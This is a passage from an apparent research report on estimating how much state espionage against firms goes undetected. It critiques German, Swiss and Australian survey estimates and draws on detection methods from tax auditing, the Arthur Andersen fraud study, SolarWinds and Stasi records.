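The Swiss interviews give an idea of the experiences behind firms' answers. Companies described 25 suspicious situations. Some had seen products much like their own suddenly appear on the market, or had dealt with supposed customers who wanted odd details but no business relationship. Others mentioned a network that stayed slow for a long time or employees who behaved strangely. At one small company, a burglar left the petty cash and took only the newest product and a laptop with its latest software. The police thought this was a targeted break-in, while the company's representative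 thought the thief simply wanted the product. The product would not have worked because the company had blocked its serial number. Firms did not follow up most of these suspicions, so nobody knows how many were right.

Suppose a share *c* of firms is certain of an incident, a further share *s* only suspects one, and a fraction *p* of the suspicions is correct. The share of firms with an incident that they noticed is then

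*c* + *p* × *s*

In the IAB survey, 8.9% of establishments reported a certain attack and another 3.1% only suspected one. The estimate must therefore lie between 8.9% and 12.0%, whatever the value of *p*. For Bitkom's 2026 survey, it could lie anywhere between 67% and 96%.

Bitkom's range used to be much narrower. In Bitkom's *Economic Security 2025* (2025), 87% of companies were certain that theft, espionage or sabotage had affected them, and 10% thought it likely. A year later, 67% were certain and 29% thought it likely, so the total barely moved, from 97% to 96%. The margin of error is about three points, so chance cannot explain the shift. A sudden drop in attacks is possible but would not explain why the share of companies with suspicions rose almost as much as the share that were certain fell. It seems more likely that companies became less sure of what had happened to them, or that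 interviewers or respondents drew the line between the two answers differently.

Bitkom is only partly right to interpret the rise in suspected cases as a growing dark figure, because the dark figure also includes incidents at companies that suspect nothing. The share of firms with suspicions can even rise because security teams have become more alert.

The change also affected Bitkom's estimate of the damage. For the first time it published a range, from €211 billion to €270.8 billion, instead of a single figure. The lower figure covers only companies that were certain. For the upper one, Bitkom assumed that 10% of companies were suspected cases, the average for 2021 to 2025. The arithmetic fits if the other 19 points of the 29% count as certain cases with the same average damage:

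€211 billion × (67 + 19) / 67 = €270.8 billion

This amounts to setting *p* at about two-thirds. The upper figure is not a true maximum, since it includes nothing for the remaining 10% or for companies that noticed nothing. Comparing the new lower figure with the 2025 figure of €289.2 billion is also misleading. Damage fell by 27%, but damage per percentage point of companies certain they were affected fell by only about 5%. Most of the apparent improvement comes from companies moving from "affected" to "probably affected".

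Zwahlen and colleagues consider such national damage estimates unreliable and cite an earlier Bitkom estimate as an example. A few very large losses can also dominate a total projected from a small sample.

### Who was behind the attack

To estimate state intrusions, a researcher needs the attribution share, which is the share of known incidents blamed on a state or someone acting for it. The published IAB questions do not cover who the attackers were, so the IAB's 8.9% combines foreign services, competitors and ordinary criminals.

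Bitkom does ask companies about foreign intelligence services. In 2026, 37% of affected companies traced at least one incident to one, up from 28% in 2025, 20% in 2024 and 7% in 2023. The latest rise largely disappears when the share is calculated across all companies.

| Bitkom survey | Certain that an incident affected them | Of these, named a foreign intelligence service | Share of all companies |
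|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 72% | 7% | 5% |
| 2024 | 81% | 20% | 16% |
| 2025 | 87% | 28% | 24% |
| 2026 | 67% | 37% | 25% |

In both 2025 and 2026, about a quarter of all companies named a foreign service. The percentage among companies certain of an incident rose because fewer companies were certain. Many more companies named a foreign service in 2025 than in 2023, but this does not necessarily mean that foreign services became five times as active.

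One reason for caution is that companies get some of their information about attackers from the authorities. Among companies that knew something about the attacker or the attack's origin, 50% had information from authorities in 2026, compared with 35% in 2025 and 24% in 2024. Only log file analysis was a more common source, at 68%. If security agencies brief more companies about foreign spies, more companies will name foreign spies in a survey, even if the number of attacks stays the same. A researcher who then compares the survey with the agencies' own case files is comparing two sources that partly rely on the same information.

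Swiss companies answered very differently. Of 72 answers about the perpetrator, 38% were "unknown", 25% former employees, 17% current employees and about 1% a foreign government. None of the companies learned of its case from a state authority. Most often, an employee, a customer or a supplier alerted them. In Bitkom's survey, by contrast, 667 of 671 affected companies said they knew something about the attacker or the origin. The Bern study is several years older and covers Switzerland rather than Germany, but an attribution share that ranges from 1% to 37% is a weak basis for counting state intrusions.

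Attribution is difficult partly because the categories of attacker overlap. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, argues that in many countries intelligence services use criminal gangs and let them choose their own targets, as long as their choices suit the government. According to DW, experts on the WISKOS project thought Germany's strict legal separation between spying for states and spying for competitors was outdated. A survey could ask firms how they know who attacked them and count only attributions backed by specific evidence. This would make the attributions more reliable but leave more cases unassigned.

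### From a survey to a national cost

The Australian Institute of Criminology's estimate of A$12.5 billion for 2023–24 is the most detailed attempt to turn survey answers into a national cost of state espionage. For cyber incidents at businesses, leaving aside stolen intellectual property, the calculation is

number of firms × share with an incident × share of incidents blamed on a state × share harmed × cost per harmed firm

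The share of businesses with an incident comes from a survey by the Australian Bureau of Statistics. In the year to June 2022, 22.1% of businesses had a cyber security incident, but most of them had experienced scams or fraud. The institute removed every business that had been scammed, which left 5.7%. It acknowledges that this also removes any other incidents at those businesses. It then adjusted the figure for each industry to reflect the higher rates at larger firms, and counted only firms with 20 or more employees.

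The institute used Verizon's worldwide data breach report, which gives figures by industry, for the share blamed on a state. The Bureau of Statistics survey supplied the share of affected firms that suffered any harm. The cost per incident came from Bitkom for medium-sized firms and from IBM for large ones.

The table works through the industry closest to technology firms, information media and telecommunications, with the middle estimate of the state's share.

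| Step | Medium-sized firms (20–199 employees) | Large firms (200 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Had an incident but no scam | 17.3% | 23.1% |
| Share of incidents blamed on a state | 36% | 36% |
| Firms with a state incident | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| Cost per harmed firm | A$969,875 | A$4.6 million |
| Cost per 1,000 firms if all suffered harm | A$60 million | A$383 million |

The industry's total is the last line multiplied by the number of firms, in thousands, and by the share harmed. The institute does not publish these two numbers for each industry, so readers cannot check the whole calculation. Its result is A$45.2 million, with a range of A$40.6 million to A$61.0 million. At the costs in the table, A$45.2 million corresponds to about 47 harmed firms if all were medium-sized, or about 10 if all were large.

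The range understates the uncertainty because only the state share varies, from 32.4% in the low estimate to 48.6% in the high one. The high figure allows for state-sponsored groups that hack for money, since espionage was a motive in only 74% of the state-sponsored breaches in Verizon's data. Neither estimate allows for errors in the survey, the share harmed or the cost per incident.

Readers can check the estimate for universities in full. In a British survey, a third of higher education institutions said that intruders had compromised their accounts or systems. The institute applied that share to Australia's public universities, which gave 13, and attributed 18% of those cases to a state. It then assumed that each case cost A$4.6 million, its figure for large firms. This gives about 2.3 incidents and a total cost of A$10.8 million, which is within the published range of A$9.6 million to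 A$14.5 million.

The state's share is the weak point in both calculations. Verizon's 36% refers to breaches in which an outsider is confirmed to have obtained data. The Australian survey also counts malware infections, defaced websites and attacks that overload a server, and states probably cause a smaller share of these. If so, applying the 36% to the survey's incidents would give too many state incidents. The institute supports its choice by noting that Verizon's overall share of 17% is close to Bitkom's 20% for 2024, which it describes as a share of incidents. But Bitkom's figure is the share of affected companies that blamed a foreign service for at least one incident, which can be much higher than the share of incidents. Bitkom's figure for the year before was 7%, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

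This step also depends on the institute's assumption that known cases show the general pattern of espionage. Verizon can classify only breaches that someone discovered. If state intruders are harder to discover than criminals, their share of all breaches is higher than their share of known breaches.

### Direct losses and defence spending

The institute estimated other losses in different ways, some of them with little connection to a survey of espionage.

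| Direct loss, 2023–24 | Basis of the estimate | Upper figure (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents at businesses | Business survey, Verizon's state share, cost per incident | 1,193.8 |
| Cyber incidents at universities | British survey, Verizon's state share, cost per incident | 14.5 |
| Insiders at businesses | Industry surveys, experts' judgement of the state's share | 324.8 |
| Insiders at universities | Suspected cases reported to intelligence agencies | 25.0 |
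| Intellectual property stolen from businesses | Business surveys, lost profits, Verizon's state share | 1,901.0 |
| Intellectual property stolen from government, non-profit bodies and universities | Research spending, rate of plagiarism in journals, Verizon's state share | 628.0 |
| Total | | 4,087.1 |

The institute began its estimate for insiders at businesses with industry figures suggesting that 21.6% of firms had a malicious insider. Experts judged that 2% of these cases involved espionage, which gives about one firm in 230. The lower estimate of A$266.6 million uses only cases that firms reported to intelligence agencies. If both estimates assume the same cost per case, as the description suggests, the agencies already knew of 82% of the estimated cases. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's view that the authorities detect only a small fraction of espionage. Either the experts'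 2% is far too low or insiders are much easier to detect than other spies.

The largest item, intellectual property stolen from businesses, depends heavily on mining, which accounts for over 70% of the losses. Research for the Australian patent office found that firms with intellectual property rights were 1.6 times as profitable as those without, and the institute assumed that theft would reverse this advantage. Mining's share is high because mining firms make large profits and Verizon attributes 55% of breaches in mining and utilities to espionage.

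The institute found no credible figure for how often spies steal research from universities and government bodies, so it used plagiarism rates instead. Journal editors in one survey had found copied content in 2 to 5% of submissions. The institute therefore assumed that thieves took 2.5% of the value of research, then applied Verizon's shares to estimate the part due to states. But plagiarism and espionage have different motives and methods, and there is no obvious reason they should be equally common.

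The remaining A$8.4 billion or so of the total is spending on protection and response, apart from undisclosed losses at federal agencies. For cyber security, the institute estimated how much each sector spends on computing and what share of that goes to security, and experts estimated what share of the security spending is due to espionage. The A$8.4 billion also includes work by intelligence agencies and the police, security vetting, and income that universities lose when they turn away foreign students they consider a risk. Only the direct losses depend on how many intrusions took place, so most of the A$8.4 billion would be unchanged if the true number were ten times higher.

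Anthony Morgan and Alexandra Voce, who produced the estimate, acknowledge many of these limits. They consider the total too low partly because the most serious effects, such as a loss of military advantage, have no clear price. They also warn that it is hard to separate spending to counter espionage from spending to counter other threats, and to trace a later business loss to a particular theft. Detection can take more than six months on average, so much of the harm from espionage in 2023–24 was not yet visible. Australia's security service, ASIO, paid for the study and supplied classified case material that outsiders cannot check.

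Better surveys could remove some of these problems. The IAB returns to most of the same establishments each year, so it could repeat its questions and use the earlier answers to catch misdated incidents, as the American crime survey does. It could also ask who was behind each attack and what evidence the firm had. That would give a more reliable count of the state intrusions that firms know about, but it would still miss those they hadn't noticed.

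## The case for inspecting firms instead of asking them

Tax evasion and accounting fraud are hard to study by asking victims, because a tax office doesn't know which returns are false and shareholders often don't know that a company has misled them. Researchers therefore look for the offences themselves, for example by checking people who are under no suspicion. The same methods could find state intrusions into companies' networks that a survey would miss because the firm never noticed them.

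### Random audits

Tax authorities choose most audits because something about the return looks wrong, so the results are a poor guide to taxpayers in general. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore also audits a random sample of individual returns and extrapolates from the findings to all such returns, as statisticians do with survey interviews. The sample was about 45,000 returns for 2001 and between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for 2007 to 2014, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The IRS now expects to sample about 4,000 a year because its resources have shrunk.

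These audits uncover things that few people would admit to an interviewer. Based on the audits for 2014 and 2015, an estimated 65% of the 21.5 million taxpayers with income from a business they owned alone understated it, by an average of about $13,500. Another 7.5% overstated it.

Random selection doesn't correct for what inspectors miss. HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020), a working paper by the British tax authority, distinguishes evasion in unaudited returns from evasion that auditors missed in the returns they checked. A random sample allows tax authorities to estimate the first. To account for the second, they multiply the auditors' findings by a factor above 1, which can affect the estimate as much as the findings themselves. In the United States, examiners' findings for 2014 to 2016 implied that individuals underreported their income tax by $145 billion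 a year. The IRS raised this to $278 billion to allow for what the examiners had missed.

Early factors came largely from auditing the same returns twice. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) describes a 1976 study in which the IRS audited returns as usual, then gave some of them to new examiners who had information records that the first examiners lacked. The new examiners found much more evasion, and the IRS used the results, along with some smaller studies, to set factors between 1.0 and 3.28 for different kinds of income and deductions. HMRC was still applying old American factors to British audits in 2020, although it acknowledged that they did not match British taxpayers well. It could not repeat the American study because its auditors had such records from the start.

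The tax evaders most like a foreign intelligence service are the most skilled ones, and random audits are bad at catching them. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* shows that random audits in the United States from 2006 to 2013 missed most of the sophisticated evasion through offshore intermediaries and pass-through businesses, whose owners pay the tax on the profits.

### What a random search of networks would need

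To apply this to espionage, a researcher would draw firms at random from a business register and send a team to search each firm's network. The team would need log-in and traffic records, disk copies from important machines and access to cloud accounts. It would also need to define in advance what counts as a finding, such as evidence of unauthorised access in the past twelve months that the team attributes to a state with reasonable confidence.

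Unlike taxpayers facing an audit, companies have no duty to let researchers search their networks. Many would refuse, because the team would see trade secrets and might find something the firm had to disclose. Spies would also have reason to target the team, whose files would describe the weak points of every firm in the sample. If 40 of 100 selected firms agreed, the result would describe only those 40, and the firms that refused might have worse defences or already suspect an intruder. Offering a free clean-up would persuade more firms to take part, but it would appeal most to those that suspected an intruder.

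Old evidence also disappears. A firm that keeps its logs for 90 days may be unable to show how an intruder got in last spring, and a careful intruder deletes traces. A search is therefore best at finding intruders who are still inside. It measures the share of firms with an intruder at a given time, which is different from the number of intrusions in a year. As long as the numbers are steady and no firm has two intruders at once, the two are related as follows:

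share of firms with an intruder = intrusions per firm per year × average stay in years

If 10% of firms have an intruder on the day of the search and intruders stay for six months on average, there are about 20 intrusions a year for every 100 firms. If they stay for one month, there are about 120. Nobody knows the average stay of intruders who are never found, so the share of firms with an intruder is a safer result to publish than the annual number of intrusions.

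A network search would also miss an employee who photographs a screen or passes on a design from memory, so it would cover only part of state intrusion as defined here, which includes insiders.

A random sample of all firms would waste most of the searches on companies that no foreign service cares about. HMRC's *Quality report* (2024) describes using a narrower sample to study undeclared foreign income. HMRC made random enquiries among people whom foreign account data had already identified. A security agency could similarly list firms whose technology interests foreign services and let researchers draw a random sample from the list. The result would apply only to firms on the list. If the list were very short, as it would be for AI developers, researchers could inspect every firm on it.

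### Correcting for missed intrusions and false alarms

Inspectors miss some intrusions and report some that never happened. Sensitivity is the chance that an inspection finds a real intrusion, and specificity is the chance that it clears a firm that has none. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain the standard correction, which dates from 1978, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

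Suppose a share *p* of firms has an intruder. Inspectors report an intrusion at a share of firms equal to

apparent rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The first part is the intrusions they find, and the second is false alarms at clean firms. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose inspectors search 40 firms and report intrusions at 8, an apparent rate of 20%. Their specificity is 0.98, so they raise a false alarm at one clean firm in 50. The table shows what the 8 reports would mean at different sensitivities.

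| Sensitivity | Estimated share of firms with an intruder | Firms with an intruder, of 40 | Intrusions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 8.2 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 15.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 64% | 25.7 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 40.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

Every row uses the same inspectors' reports. If sensitivity is 0.9, the share of firms reported to have an intruder is close to the true share, while a sensitivity of 0.2 would mean that every firm in the sample has one. Below 0.2, the formula gives an impossible share of more than 100%, so the findings rule out a sensitivity that low, apart from sampling error.

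Sampling error is large in such a small study. The formula from Edwards and colleagues gives the 37.5% in the second row a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, even if the sensitivity is exactly 0.5. Searching four times as many firms would halve that margin but would not help a researcher choose between the rows.

Specificity matters most when intrusions are rare. If specificity were 0.80 instead of 0.98, 40 clean firms would produce 8 false alarms, and the estimated share would be zero. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example from an East African study, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate check, the test had correctly identified 208 of 221 infected people and 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises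 because the test was checked on only 32 uninfected people.

Inspectors searching for state intruders can raise a false alarm by blaming a government for a real break-in by criminals. Attributions differ widely between surveys, so a specificity of 0.98 may be optimistic.

Researchers also cannot simply assume that a search team's sensitivity will be the same as in tests elsewhere. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) stresses that a test's accuracy depends on the population as well as on the test. A team that finds nearly all criminal malware in hospitals may find few of a foreign intelligence service's intrusions into a chip design firm.

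### Comparing inspectors

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a method, called detection-controlled estimation, for working out what auditors miss from the audit results themselves. An offence appears in those results only if someone commits it and an auditor detects it:

P(detected offence) = P(offence) × P(detection, given an offence)

The data show only the rate of detected evasion. If auditors find evasion in 20% of returns, the true rate could be 20%, with auditors catching every case, or 40%, with auditors catching half.

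To separate the probability of evasion from the probability of detection, a researcher needs something that affects only one of them. The choice of examiner is a good candidate because taxpayers file before they know who will audit them, so the examiner's skill cannot influence whether they cheat. If two examiners receive similar returns and one finds evasion twice as often, the difference must be in detection. Wealth would be a poor choice because rich taxpayers may both evade more and hide it better.

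Feinstein applied the method to American random audits for 1982 and 1985. One equation predicted how much each taxpayer evaded, using income, tax rate, occupation and similar characteristics. The other predicted what fraction the examiner found, using the examiner's grade and the complexity of the return. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 cases, and the model estimated a separate detection rate for each of them. On average, examiners found about half of the evaded income, which gave factors of 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985. The resulting national totals were within 2% of the IRS's own, which relied mainly on the 1976 study.

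A search of company networks could use the same design if researchers assigned teams to firms at random. Suppose one team finds intruders at 12% of its firms and another at 6%. Apart from chance, the first team must be twice as good at finding them. But comparing teams doesn't show how much the best one misses. If the first team misses nothing, the true share of firms with intruders is 12%, and if it misses half, the true share is 24%.

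Feinstein acknowledged that in one version of the model, the data cannot determine the absolute detection rate. Other versions can estimate it only because they assume a particular mathematical form for the equations, and their estimates for the best examiners ranged from about 75% to over 90%. The model also put the detection rate slightly lower for overstated deductions than for hidden income, which is implausible because overstated deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to detect.

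The IRS now uses this method to estimate what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. GAO reports that the IRS doesn't know whether the result is too high or too low. The estimate leaves out evasion that every examiner misses, and an examiner who wrongly finds evasion can push it up. In a search for spies, a team that treated every odd log-in as espionage would look like the best one. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million. They generally picked out different problems than ordinary examiners did, so even the best ordinary examiner may overlook whole types of evasion.

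The method also needs a lot of data. HMRC tried it on its own random audits and gave up because it had too few cases per officer. HMRC's paper gives a minimum of 15 similar cases per auditor, so a sample of 40 firms would be enough for only two search teams. At an apparent rate of 20%, each team would find about four intrusions, far too few to compare the teams.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

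Inspectors' detection rates can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to the offences. In late 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon after. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. Its clients had to find new auditors, who were anxious not to miss another Enron. Journalists and investors also looked harder at these companies.

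In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because the misconduct had already started, the extra scrutiny could not have deterred it.

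Suppose fraud was equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients. The rate of discovered fraud there is then the true rate. At the other companies it is the true rate multiplied by the share normally caught. Dividing one by the other removes the true rate:

share normally caught = discovered rate at other companies / discovered rate at former Andersen clients

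The researchers did this for four kinds of misconduct. The numbers of cases in the table follow from their published totals and ratios.

| Misconduct discovered by the end of 2003 | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Share normally caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
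| Securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Enforcement cases by the securities regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

For their main estimate, Dyck and colleagues combined the first two rows, because new auditors are best placed to expose accounting problems. This gives a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 45%. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light through a lawsuit. These frauds are alleged, since the companies settled without a verdict. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% of large companies were committing fraud, detected or not.

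The first assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, holds up fairly well. In 1998 to 2000, before the scandal, auditors had exposed fraud at 1.9% of Andersen's clients and 2.0% of other companies. Scores that predict manipulation from a company's accounts did not show Andersen's clients to be worse. The researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference. However, the ratio for shareholder lawsuits was still 0.63. With only 53 cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

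The second assumption is almost certainly false because some fraud must have survived the extra scrutiny, so the estimate of undetected fraud is too low. If the new scrutiny exposed only 80% of fraud at former Andersen clients, the share normally caught would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. Extra scrutiny of other companies after Enron would also lower the estimate, because it would raise the number of frauds discovered in the comparison group. A researcher can therefore treat the result as a minimum for hidden fraud without knowing how thorough the new auditors were.

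The 29% figure depends on only seven frauds at former Andersen clients, which is a more serious problem than the paper suggests. Dyck and colleagues describe their results as stable when they leave out particular industries, but this figure rises to 59% without communication and transport companies. The estimate from corrected accounts, which uses 168 cases, barely changes. An earlier version of the study, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that one quarter of fraud is normally caught and that one in seven companies engages in it.

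A model of how executives manipulate earnings, mentioned in the 2023 paper, put the detection rate at only 6%, although it covered a broader range of accounting violations. The Andersen study is more convincing because it uses an actual change in scrutiny, but its figure of one third applies to accounting fraud at large American companies around 2001, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for espionage.

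### SolarWinds as a forced search

An equivalent for espionage would be an event that made one group of firms search their networks for a reason unrelated to whether spies had already broken in. The SolarWinds case of 2020 comes closest. That December, the security company FireEye, while investigating a break-in to its own systems, discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program. SolarWinds said that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected update. The US government ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the software, and thousands of organisations had to check their networks at about the same time. The government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

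In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, said that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is less than 1% of the customers that had installed the update. The update gave the intruders a way into the other customers' systems too, but they apparently did not use it. A count of state intrusions could therefore be about 110 or 18,000, depending on whether it includes unused entry points.

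To repeat the Andersen study, a researcher would have to exclude the Orion campaign itself and count older, unrelated intrusions that Orion customers discovered while searching for it. Andersen's former clients had likewise committed their frauds independently of Enron, and the scandal only exposed them. The researcher would then compare the rate of these discoveries with the rate at similar firms that did not use Orion. No public data set records these discoveries for both groups.

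Even with such data, the second assumption would fail badly. Andersen's clients got new auditors who went through the accounts as a whole, while most Orion customers looked for the specific files and internet addresses that investigators had published. Such a search can find one intruder and miss another, so a firm that found no trace of the Russian campaign had not established that its network was clean. The searches did sometimes turn up something else. Microsoft, for example, reported a second piece of malicious software on Orion systems that probably came from a different intruder.

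Firms without Orion would also be an imperfect comparison group. They too read the news and searched their networks, and the head of the US cybersecurity agency said in January 2021 that about 30% of the campaign's known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. Both facts would make the two groups look more alike and the normal detection rate look too high. Orion customers also included many large organisations and government agencies, which foreign services target more than others. Researchers could reduce that bias by matching firms by size and industry.

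The SolarWinds campaign shows that large, well-funded organisations can fail to notice espionage. The malicious updates were available from March 2020, and FireEye raised the alarm nine months later. Even if five of the roughly 110 known victims had recognised the intrusion themselves by then, the awareness rate would have been under 5%. That rate can't be generalised to all espionage, because a campaign that victims notice in its first week never becomes a case like SolarWinds.

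### Measuring what inspectors miss

The main objection to inspecting firms is that nobody knows how likely an inspection is to detect a skilled state intruder. Without that figure, the 8 reports at 40 firms could mean that 20% of firms have an intruder or that all of them do. Selecting firms at random does not solve this problem, and Feinstein's method estimates only how many intruders the best team can find, not how many there are.

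Researchers can partly measure how well search teams detect intrusions by planting test intrusions. Feinstein suggested giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases to calibrate the others. With networks, researchers can create the cases themselves. Hired testers would break into some of the participating firms with the consent of one or two executives, using the methods of a known foreign service and leaving its usual traces. The search teams would not know which firms contained a planted intrusion. Researchers would then calculate the share of planted intrusions that the teams found and exclude them from the count of real ones.

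If the teams found 10 of 20 plants, the estimated sensitivity would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73%. Given the 8 reports, that interval implies that between 25% and 72% of firms have an intruder. If the teams found 50 of 100 plants, the estimated share of firms would narrow to about 31% to 47%. Both ranges leave out the sampling error from searching only 40 firms, so a useful study would need more firms as well as more plants.

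Researchers could estimate specificity similarly, by having the teams search newly built networks that nobody has broken into. The teams would probably raise more false alarms on real networks, because those contain years of forgotten accounts and odd software.

Testers can only copy methods they know about, mostly from intrusions that someone discovered. Suppose teams find half of the intrusions that use known methods and none of those that use unknown ones. If 40% of real intrusions use unknown methods, the true sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the estimated share of firms with an intruder rises from 37.5% to 64%. A sensitivity measured with plants is therefore likely to be too high and the resulting estimate too low. As in the Andersen study, the estimate would be a minimum, if researchers had the false-alarm rate right.

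Another approach is to have two teams search the same firm. The IRS can't check its examiners this way because, as its officials told GAO, it cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. Two search teams, however, can work on copies of the same records. Lewis and Torgerson explain how using two imperfect tests in two populations can be enough to estimate both how common a condition is and how accurate the tests are. Each firm has one of four results (both teams find an intruder, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does), so two industries provide six independent numbers. The six unknowns are the share of firms with an intruder in each industry and the sensitivity and specificity of each team. The method works poorly if intrusions are about equally common in the two industries.

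It also requires the teams to make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely with skilled intruders. Suppose 100 firms have one intruder each, and 50 of the intruders are careless and 50 very careful. Each team finds 40 of the careless ones and none of the careful ones. If the second team finds 32 of the first team's 40, its sensitivity appears to be 80% and the total appears to be 50, which leaves out all the careful intruders. Capture-recapture, a related method that estimates a total from overlapping lists of detected cases, has the same weakness. Using teams with very different methods, such as one that examines network traffic and one that examines the machines, would reduce the problem, but an intruder who deceives both would still go uncounted.

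Planted intrusions could also improve surveys. If testers broke into firms without telling the security staff, researchers could estimate the share of intrusions that firms notice, which a questionnaire cannot measure. If firms noticed one planted intrusion in four and 4% of surveyed firms reported a state intrusion, the corrected share would be about 16%. This correction again applies only to methods that testers can copy. For other methods, researchers need evidence from the intruders' side, such as opened archives or leaked files.

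## What spies' own records show about undetected cases

Criminologists also use self-report surveys, which ask people what offences they have committed. In the 1940s, James Wallerstein and Clement Wyle showed a list of 49 offences to about 1,700 adults, mostly New Yorkers, and 99% admitted to at least one. These surveys don't depend on the victim noticing the crime, because a shoplifter knows about the theft even if the shop doesn't. If a group of teenagers admits to 1,000 thefts and says they were caught for 30 of them, the detection rate is 3%.

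Researchers cannot sample spies in this way because there is no list to draw from, and a spy who answered honestly could go to prison. Most spies also know little beyond their own cases. *Die HV A und ihre Militärspionage* (Müller-Enbergs, 2021) describes how officers of East Germany's foreign intelligence service shared offices without knowing what their colleagues were working on. Two units could each run an informant in the same organisation without knowing about the other's. Even a willing spy might not know whether they had been detected, because a security service that identifies a spy may watch them instead of arresting them.

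Spies who volunteer their stories are a poor substitute for a representative sample. Herbstritt (2017), in *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik*, notes that memoirs by West Germans who spied for the East come almost entirely from people who believe they acted out of conviction. Court files suggest that only a small minority kept such convictions over the years.

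Researchers can instead use offender-side records, which are accounts of operations kept by those who carried them out. They take the operations in the record, find out which ones the victim or its government knew about at the time, and calculate

detection share = listed operations known to the victim or its government / all listed operations

The detection share can be higher than the awareness rate *a*, because it includes cases that only the government knew about.

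### The Stasi's database of stolen information

East Germany left the best-studied records of this kind. The HVA, the foreign intelligence arm of the Ministry for State Security (the Stasi), destroyed almost its entire archive in the first half of 1990. But a database called SIRA survived, and specialists made it readable again in 1998. According to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, SIRA covers 189,725 pieces of information that the HVA received between 1970 and 1989, and gives the date of receipt and the source's code name for each.

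In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used SIRA to measure what East Germany gained, comparing the flow of stolen information with changes in the productivity gap between West and East German industries. They found that espionage significantly narrowed the gap, and estimated that without it, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If the actual ratio was 50%, for example, it would have been about 43% without the spies. The estimate has to separate the effect of espionage from that of other support, since planners who wanted an industry to catch up may have given it more investment as well as more stolen designs.

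Because the entries come from the spies, the estimate includes thefts that West German companies never noticed. It also doesn't rely on the HVA's figures for the benefits, which rose from about 300 million East German marks in the 1970s to almost 1.5 billion in East Germany's last years. Müller-Enbergs suspects in *Jak to było naprawdę z sukcesami wywiadu Stasi na Zachodzie* that factory directors and ministers inflated those figures.

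SIRA is less useful for estimating a detection share. It was a catalogue of incoming information, so it doesn't record whether a company had noticed the theft. It also counts pieces of information rather than intrusions. An informant code-named "Seemann" at the computer maker Digital Equipment delivered 4,900 reports between 1976 and 1989, while "Stein", at IBM in Mainz, delivered 37. If West Germany had caught only "Seemann", the detection share for these two would be 50% counting by informant and 99% counting by report. Neither figure would measure how much of the damage West Germany had detected, because most of the gains came from relatively few high-quality pieces, according to Glitz and Meyersson.

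### How many agents West Germany had found

Counting agents avoids this problem. Some were certainly known before 1989. The most famous, Günter Guillaume, was an aide in the chancellor's office. Police arrested him in April 1974, 18 years after he moved to the West. Others were never caught. Herbstritt describes Fritz Cloos, who spied in West Germany for Romania's Securitate from 1961 until 1987, when the service retired him because he was 78. The journalist William Totok made the case public in 2014, using archive files.

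Calculating a detection share requires totals for both groups, and historians have published several figures that could be mistaken for either total. *West-Arbeit des MfS* (Fischer 2002), a review of a book on Stasi operations in the West, gives a much higher total than Herbstritt does.

| West Germans who spied for East Germany | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Working for the HVA in 1989 | 1,550 | Stasi-Mediathek |
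| Working for the whole ministry in the late 1980s | about 3,000 | Herbstritt |
| Worked for the ministry at any time in 40 years | about 12,000 | Herbstritt |
| Recruited during the Cold War | 20,000 to 30,000 | Fischer |
| Investigated in the 1990s | about 3,000 | Herbstritt |
| Charged in the 1990s | about 500 | Herbstritt |

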